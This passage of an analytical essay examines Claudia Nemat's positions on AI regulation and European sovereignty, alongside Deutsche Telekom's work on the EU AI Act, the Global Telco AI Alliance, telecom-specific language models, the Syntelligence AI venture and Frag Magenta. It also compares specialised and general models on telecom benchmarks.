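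Flexibility is also hard to reconcile with the predictable telecommunications rules she had asked for in 2017. If politicians can change a rule quickly, a company can't plan ten years ahead around it. Perhaps she would have answered that networks last for decades and AI products for months, but she does not discuss the conflict in her signed articles.

Nemat supported some binding laws. In *Technology for people*, she called for an international convention on cyber security and for harmonised criminal law on states' responsibility for cybercrime from their territory. For people who build AI, she suggested a softer measure, a "Hippocratic Oath" for software engineers, according to TelcoTitans' *DT's Nemat puts focus on the human factor at heart of AI*. Such an oath would be harder to enforce than in medicine, because licensing authorities can stop a doctor from practising, while software engineers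 generally need no licence. An employer can also replace an engineer who refuses to build a harmful system.

Nemat appears to have left no detailed public position on the AI Act. Her signed articles were all published before the Act was proposed. The likeliest occasion for her to discuss it was the DLD panel in January 2025, five months after it came into force, but DLD's written description of the panel doesn't mention the law. DLD's *Competitiveness, Innovation and European Values* also introduces her fellow panellist Mario Nava as head of the Commission department that helps EU countries with reforms, not the one in charge of the Act.

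The scoring algorithms that Nemat criticised in 2018 resemble the social scoring that the Act bans. However, most of the debate about the Act concerns the duties for high-risk systems, and her example does not indicate what she thought of those.

### Deutsche Telekom and Höttges on regulation

The company's official attitude to the Act is cooperative. Deutsche Telekom's *The EU AI Act at Telekom* describes the law's aim as promoting innovation while minimising risks, and offers no criticism. The company reviewed all its AI applications in the EU for prohibited systems and found "no indication" that it uses or sells any. This is a modest result, since the company checked itself and few of the banned practices relate to a telecoms business. It is now adding its procedure for classifying AI systems to its existing security and privacy check.

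Deutsche Telekom also works on the rules through industry associations, among them the mobile operators' GSMA, and through European standard-setting, according to its *Our action areas digital ethics*. In *Connect Europe GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), the two associations welcomed the Commission's plan to simplify its digital rules. They complained of an "overly complex regulatory landscape" but also saw a need for regulation that balances fundamental rights and innovation. That position is general enough for almost any company to accept, as is Nemat and Al-Saleh's view that rules should be well considered.

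Deutsche Telekom's CEO, Höttges, has been much blunter than Nemat. "What Europe needs is a DOGE," he said in Barcelona in March 2025, according to MSNBC's *'What Europe needs is a DOGE,' Deutsche Telekom CEO says* (2025). He meant the American government's cost-cutting department, then associated with Elon Musk. Nemat was still on the board, but in 2019 she had asked for "agile principles" in public administration. She had left by November 2025, when Höttges and the head of the French operator Orange jointly demanded sweeping policy reform, according to Capacity's *Europe on the brink* (2025).

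She had also left by April 2026, when Höttges spoke at the opening of Hannover Messe, an industrial fair. *Tim Höttges at Hannover Messe* (Langkamp, 2026), the company's own account, records no criticism of AI rules, though such accounts can leave out awkward remarks. Höttges described different levels of sovereignty. A customer can control its data, the running of its systems or the technology itself, which means depending less on suppliers outside Europe. He did not think every application needed the highest level. This is a more modest goal than Nemat's counter model, and it suits a company that relies on American suppliers for much of its AI.

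Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the fair to free industrial AI from an "overly restrictive straitjacket", according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), and to exempt it from the AI rules where possible, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). Nemat is not on record asking for such an exemption.

### The Digital Omnibus

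By then the EU was already revising the law. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, simplifying the reporting of cybersecurity incidents and loosening data protection rules for training AI. The head of Siemens, Roland Busch, thought the changes were too limited to help much, The Star reported. The AI part of the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a new ban.

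| Date | What takes effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act comes into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on apps that create fake nude images of people |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
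| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendment came into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than they needed to, while those that had delayed were lucky. The predictable regulation that Nemat wanted in 2017 would have avoided this. But the technical standards describing how developers can comply were not ready, so keeping the old date would also have caused problems.

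On 30 November 2026, the EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026). The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit systems begin just after the first 12 of those months, so European developers will not face them for most of that period. Neither will their American and Chinese competitors, because the Act applies the same rules to everyone who sells in Europe.

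## The Telco AI Alliance and Telekom's AI products

In the "Sputnik" article, Nemat had asked for more freedom for rivals to develop technology together. In July 2023 she backed such a project when Deutsche Telekom formed the Global Telco AI Alliance (GTAA) with SK Telecom of South Korea, Singtel of Singapore and e& of the United Arab Emirates. The four operators signed a memorandum in Seoul and agreed to build a "Telco AI Platform" for digital assistants and other services. They sell mostly in different countries, so their cooperation threatened competition less than the mergers she had defended.

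In Deutsche Telekom's announcement, Nemat said she was pleased that the alliance stood for "bridging the gap between Europe and Asia". She also welcomed its open-vendor approach: "Depending on the application, we can use the best technology." A press officer may have written both sentences, but she mentioned Europe and Asia again in February 2024, when the alliance announced plans for a joint venture, so the link between the two regions was at least a recurring part of the message.

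The alliance also fits Nemat's idea of a European counter-model. She had never called for self-sufficiency, and the alliance gave Deutsche Telekom partners from outside the US and China. But Deutsche Telekom was the only European member, and the first AI suppliers it named were American, so the alliance did not give Europe its own AI technology.

### The case for a Telco LLM

The first project was a language model for customer service. Deutsche Telekom and SK Telecom signed a letter of intent to develop it, probably in autumn 2023. Nemat said the companies needed to "adapt existing large language models and train them with our unique data", according to Fulde in *SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom develop LLM for telcos*. The two companies planned to work with AI companies such as Anthropic (Claude) and Meta (Llama), and to present a first version in the first quarter of 2024.

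SK Telecom's ties to Anthropic were probably one reason for choosing the company, alongside technical merit. After the alliance's launch, SK Telecom had invested another $100 million in Anthropic and agreed to build a multilingual telecom model with it. An operator that owns part of a supplier has a reason to prefer that supplier's product, which fits poorly with an open-vendor approach.

In February 2024 the alliance, which by then included SoftBank of Japan, announced plans for a joint venture to develop such models in Korean, English, German, Arabic and Japanese. According to Fulde (2024), the argument for these models was that general ones have too little information about the tariffs, contracts and routers that customers ask about.

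To fill the gap, Deutsche Telekom pseudonymised chats from its customer service, replacing details such as names and customer numbers with codes. The developers then used the chats to fine-tune a general model. SK Telecom described its method more fully in April 2024, in a briefing covered by The Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*. Its engineers selected data on tariffs, membership schemes and internal guidelines, and used it to train several general models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the company's own model. People then rated the answers, and the engineers trained the models further to favour the kind of answer the raters found useful. Finally, the engineers tested the models. If a model did badly at a task, such as recognising the type of request a customer was making, they collected more data on that task and trained the model again.

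Fulde's claim that pseudonymising the chats ensures compliance with data protection law is too strong. A customer may mention her illness or her neighbour's name in a message, and EU law generally treats pseudonymised data as personal data when the company can trace it back to someone.

Developers can also supply the missing knowledge without training the model, by a method called retrieval. The chatbot searches the operator's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a general model with the question. If Deutsche Telekom changes a tariff on 1 May, staff replace one document and the chatbot can use the new price the same day. A model fine-tuned on the old price may repeat it until engineers train it again. Fine-tuning is better for things that change slowly, such as the words customers use for a broken router, so tariffs were a poor example of the need for it.

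Some of the partners had tried both general and customised models. In TM Forum's *DTW24-Ignite* (2024), Singtel's chief information officer, William Woo, called it "pretty painful" to get consistent answers from a general model by giving it better instructions. He said a customised model "definitely outperforms" a general one on telecom tasks, but gave no figures.

### Frag Magenta as the example

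Frag Magenta ("Ask Magenta"), Deutsche Telekom's German service chatbot, was to be among the first to benefit. It has been in service since 2016, and by the time of the letter of intent it could handle more than 380 kinds of request. If a customer writes that her internet connection has failed, it can test and restart the line. If that doesn't help, or if she asks for a person, an employee takes over the chat.

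According to the announcement of the letter of intent, Frag Magenta had conducted over four million dialogues in the previous year, presumably 2022, and solved more than a third of concerns immediately. These results predate the planned model, so they are not evidence for it. They also mean that the chatbot failed to solve up to two thirds of concerns immediately. The company did not define "solved", so the figure may include customers who gave up and closed the chat.

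In February 2024, Nemat said that generative AI was already handling more than 100,000 customer service dialogues a month in Germany. That would be about 30% of Frag Magenta's traffic, if all of these dialogues went through it and its total was still four million a year. She did not say how many answers were right or how many customers asked for a person, so the figure does not measure quality. It also slightly weakens her case for telecom models, which she presented as an improvement still to come, because generative AI was already doing this work without them.

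Nemat added that the new models would make Frag Magenta "even more human-centric", because AI would personalise its conversations. She uses the term much more narrowly here than in her articles, where human-centered technology means that people decide what technology may do. Personalised answers may make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but they don't give customers any more say over what it does.

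### What became of the joint model

The alliance missed its first target date. Developers were still fine-tuning the model at the end of February 2024, and in June the five operators signed a joint venture agreement "to co-develop and launch" it. They promised equal investments and showed how a fine-tuned model could suggest answers to call-centre staff during a call and do the paperwork afterwards. Jan Hofmann, who led Deutsche Telekom's AI programme, was the company's panellist, not Nemat (Deutsche Telekom, 2024).

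The alliance's joint venture, Syntelligence AI, was formed only in late 2025, according to The Mobile Network's *Syntelligence AI is the Global Telco AI Alliance now* (2026). *Global telcos form London AI venture to fight spam calls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Prateek Choudhary, started in October 2025. Nemat had left Deutsche Telekom the month before. Reports from March 2025 conflict on whether the venture already existed. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT-led Telecom Alliance GTAA Accelerates LLM Development* (2025), based on an SK Telecom announcement, reports the establishment of the venture at that month's Mobile World Congress. Deutsche Telekom's *Global Telco AI Alliance* (2025), a factsheet for the same event, correctly describes it as still "to be formed" once regulators had approved it.

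Syntelligence AI is small, with nine employees and $37.5 million in funding in early 2026, or about $7.5 million from each operator, according to TelecomTV's *Five major telcos pump $37.5m into AI venture* (2026), based on a Singtel filing. SK Telecom's $100 million investment in Anthropic was more than 13 times its share of Syntelligence AI's funding.

The new company postponed the telecom model it was meant to build. Choudhary told The Mobile Network that general models had become so good that training on telecom data would bring no great advantage for his first product. He thought customer service might still need a special model, but called even that "a little bit questionable", because a general model can now read an operator's documents when a question comes in. In March 2026 he told TelecomTV that the venture still planned a telecom model "at some point", but would build one if it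 turned out to need it. A year earlier, Deutsche Telekom had said in a factsheet that telecom applications "work better if powered by telco tuned AI".

Syntelligence AI is instead developing protection against scam calls. Before the phone rings, the system checks the network for warning signs, such as a number that has called 25 others in the past two hours. The customer can let an AI assistant answer and ask what the caller wants. If she answers herself and has agreed to monitoring, the system listens and warns her if, for example, the caller presses her for credit card details. Phone makers and app developers can't see most of the network data, so Nemat's point about the value of operators' "unique data" is more convincing here than for chatbots.

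By the 2026 congress, Deutsche Telekom was integrating the anti-scam system at OTE, its Greek subsidiary, according to TelcoTitans' *DT picks Greece as first stop for Syntelligence AI venture* (2026). The founding operators compare the system with rival products and are not obliged to buy it. Terrapinn's *Syntelligence AI*, an undated trade-fair entry, also advertises only the anti-scam system, and there is no sign that the venture has released a Telco LLM since.

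#### SK Telecom's own model

SK Telecom did deploy such a model. Its customer service staff have used one since mid-October 2024, according to the company, and a version based on Claude was running in its call centre by March 2025. The best-known result, a 68% fall in low-quality answers, compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, as Anthropic's *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude* makes clear. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'* instead presents it as a change in the call centre after the model arrived.

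That is a fairer test of what Nemat proposed, and the result supports her. But it comes from a supplier's advertisement, and neither company published the questions or the number of bad answers. Staff also rated the AI's help during calls 34% higher than before, but SK Telecom had combined Claude with its own retrieval system, so the improvement can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. The comparison is also with a Claude model from 2024 or early 2025, and a newer general model might make fewer mistakes without special training, which was Choudhary's point.

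By March 2026, SK Telecom was promoting A.X K1, a foundation model it developed in-house, as part of a "Sovereign AI Package" for customers who want to keep AI under national control. SK Telecom (2026) said its chief executive planned to present the model to Höttges in Barcelona.

### Whether specialised models are still better

The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, runs a public leaderboard that compares AI models on seven sets of telecom tasks. In an earlier round, probably in 2025, general models from the leading AI companies did best overall, but a Google model fine-tuned by the American operator AT&T scored highest at finding faults in 5G networks. In *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, the GSMA's Louis Powell recommended combining general models with fine-tuned ones.

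In 2026 specialised models took the lead overall. The top score below comes from Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026), and the rest come from *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026).

| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TelecomGPT-R1, large version | Telecom | 89.6% |
| TelecomGPT-R1, small version | Telecom | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 75.6% |
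| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | General | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 59.3% |

The small version's score is impressive because DeepSeek-V3 is about 75 times as large. To build the small version, developers trained Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 67,000 examples using a single machine with eight AI chips. A company of Deutsche Telekom's size could easily pay for that alone, so sharing the cost was a weak reason for the alliance by 2026, although partners could still contribute languages and data.

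However, the three leading general models have newer successors, and the tests cover engineering topics (technical standards, network faults and calculations). A model that does well on them may still lack any information about a German customer's contract. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026) criticises existing telecom tests for lacking "product-specific information", which is what Nemat wanted to teach a chatbot. Only 16% of the industry's generative AI deployments were in network operations, according to GSMA (2026). The leaderboard is therefore good evidence for specialised models in the network, but not in customer service, where Nemat made her case.

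The joint effort she had called for has moved to larger and more open groups. In March 2026 the GSMA launched Open Telco AI, which offers models, data and computing power to anyone who wants to develop telecom AI. AT&T supplied the first family of models, which users had downloaded over 16 million times by May, according to *OTel* (2026). SK Telecom and SoftBank contribute data, models or use cases, while the GSMA lists Deutsche Telekom only as a participant. In November 2026 the GSMA and the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, agreed to work together on the programme, but without funding or a timetable (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*). Deutsche Telekom also helped found another industry group, the AI-Native Telco Accelerator, in June 2026 (Le Maistre, 2026, *Major telecom names launch the AI-Native Telco Accelerator (ANTA)*).

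### The AI phone, Magenta AI and RAN Guardian

While the joint model was delayed, Nemat presented products that relied on other companies' models. In March 2025 she hosted a keynote in Barcelona on the AI phone and Magenta AI, a set of AI services for customers. In its congress programme, Deutsche Telekom promised "real progress for people, businesses, and society", delivered "in a human-centered way". Her guests included Aravind Srinivas, head of Perplexity, the American AI company that supplied Magenta AI's search, and Andreas Blattmann, co-founder of the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs.

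The AI phone was meant to free people from switching between apps. In one of her films, Nemat used it to find a present. A digital assistant searched the shops and offered a list, and she only had to choose. This is human-centered in that it saves effort and leaves the final decision to a person. But the assistant selects which presents she sees, and a shop might pay to be on the list. By the standard of Nemat's own articles, the customer should be able to find out why the assistant chose these presents.

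RAN Guardian is an agent that Deutsche Telekom built with Google Cloud and Google's Gemini 2.0 model. It works in the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts, where it detects events and reallocates capacity. If a concert draws 20,000 people to a field outside a small town, the agent can prepare the nearby masts before calls start to fail. Customers benefit without seeing the agent or having to do anything, so human control over it rests with the company's engineers, who need to know what it changed and be able to undo it.

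Deutsche Telekom also wanted AI to lower its costs. Its description of Nemat's film on self-managing networks puts productivity first among the benefits, ahead of network quality. At the 2024 investor event, the company put "AI-led cost reduction and efficiency" at the centre of its strategy, and Höttges was to oversee the use of AI personally, according to TelcoTitans' *All Claudia Nemat articles*. The aim of cutting costs doesn't make the products bad for customers, but it means "human-centered" described only part of their purpose.

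### Open choice and European sovereignty

Deutsche Telekom's suppliers and planned partners in Nemat's time included Anthropic, Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI, all American companies. The open-vendor approach protected Deutsche Telekom against dependence on any one of them. If Google doubled its prices, Deutsche Telekom could move a service to OpenAI, and the threat of switching might be enough to keep prices down. The approach also made technical sense because the best model changed every few months.

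Being able to choose among five American suppliers helps Telekom bargain, but it does little to reduce the dependence that Nemat described in the "Sputnik" article. All five fall under the CLOUD Act, and US restrictions on exports of AI services could cut Telekom off from several of them at once.

It may even deepen that dependence. Under the open-vendor approach, a European supplier wins a contract only if its model is already the best for the job. But young companies often need large customers before they can become the best, which is partly why Nemat wanted Europe to promote champions. A politician might have reserved some contracts for European companies, but Nemat was a manager who had to offer customers a good service that year. She appears never to have discussed this conflict in public.

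A shared Telco LLM could have reduced operators' dependence on AI developers, depending on which model the alliance built it from. Operators can download open models such as Llama and run them on their own computers, so the developer can't switch them off. But they use Claude through a cloud service, and SK Telecom's fine-tuned version runs on Amazon's. Harrison Lung of e& wanted the joint model to give telecom companies "true ownership" of the value it created, though they could hardly own a model that existed only on a supplier's servers. The GSMA has since made a similar argument for open models. Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* reports that an operator with its own fine-tuned model is less likely to lose access suddenly.

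Fine-tuning also makes it harder to change suppliers. An operator that has trained Llama on its chats has to repeat the training and testing if it moves to another model. With retrieval, it keeps its documents and replaces only the model. Choudhary's method therefore suits the open-vendor approach better than a fine-tuned Telco LLM does.

#### After Nemat's departure

In December 2025, soon after Nemat left, Deutsche Telekom agreed a multi-year partnership with the American company OpenAI to develop AI services for customers, and planned to give staff across the company ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom launch multi-year AI collaboration* (2025). The agreement also covers customer service, where Nemat had wanted a model trained on the operators' own data.

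The company was also investing in computing power in Germany. In June 2025, while Nemat was still on the board, it announced an AI cloud for industry with the American chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies presented the details in November, after she had left. They planned a centre in Munich with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips, which would cost about one billion euros and open in early 2026.

The Munich centre addresses a weakness in Nemat's "Sputnik" proposals, which left out chips and data centres. A German manufacturer can train a model there without sending its designs abroad, and Deutsche Telekom runs the service. But the chips are American, so a US export ban could still stop the centre from replacing them or adding more.
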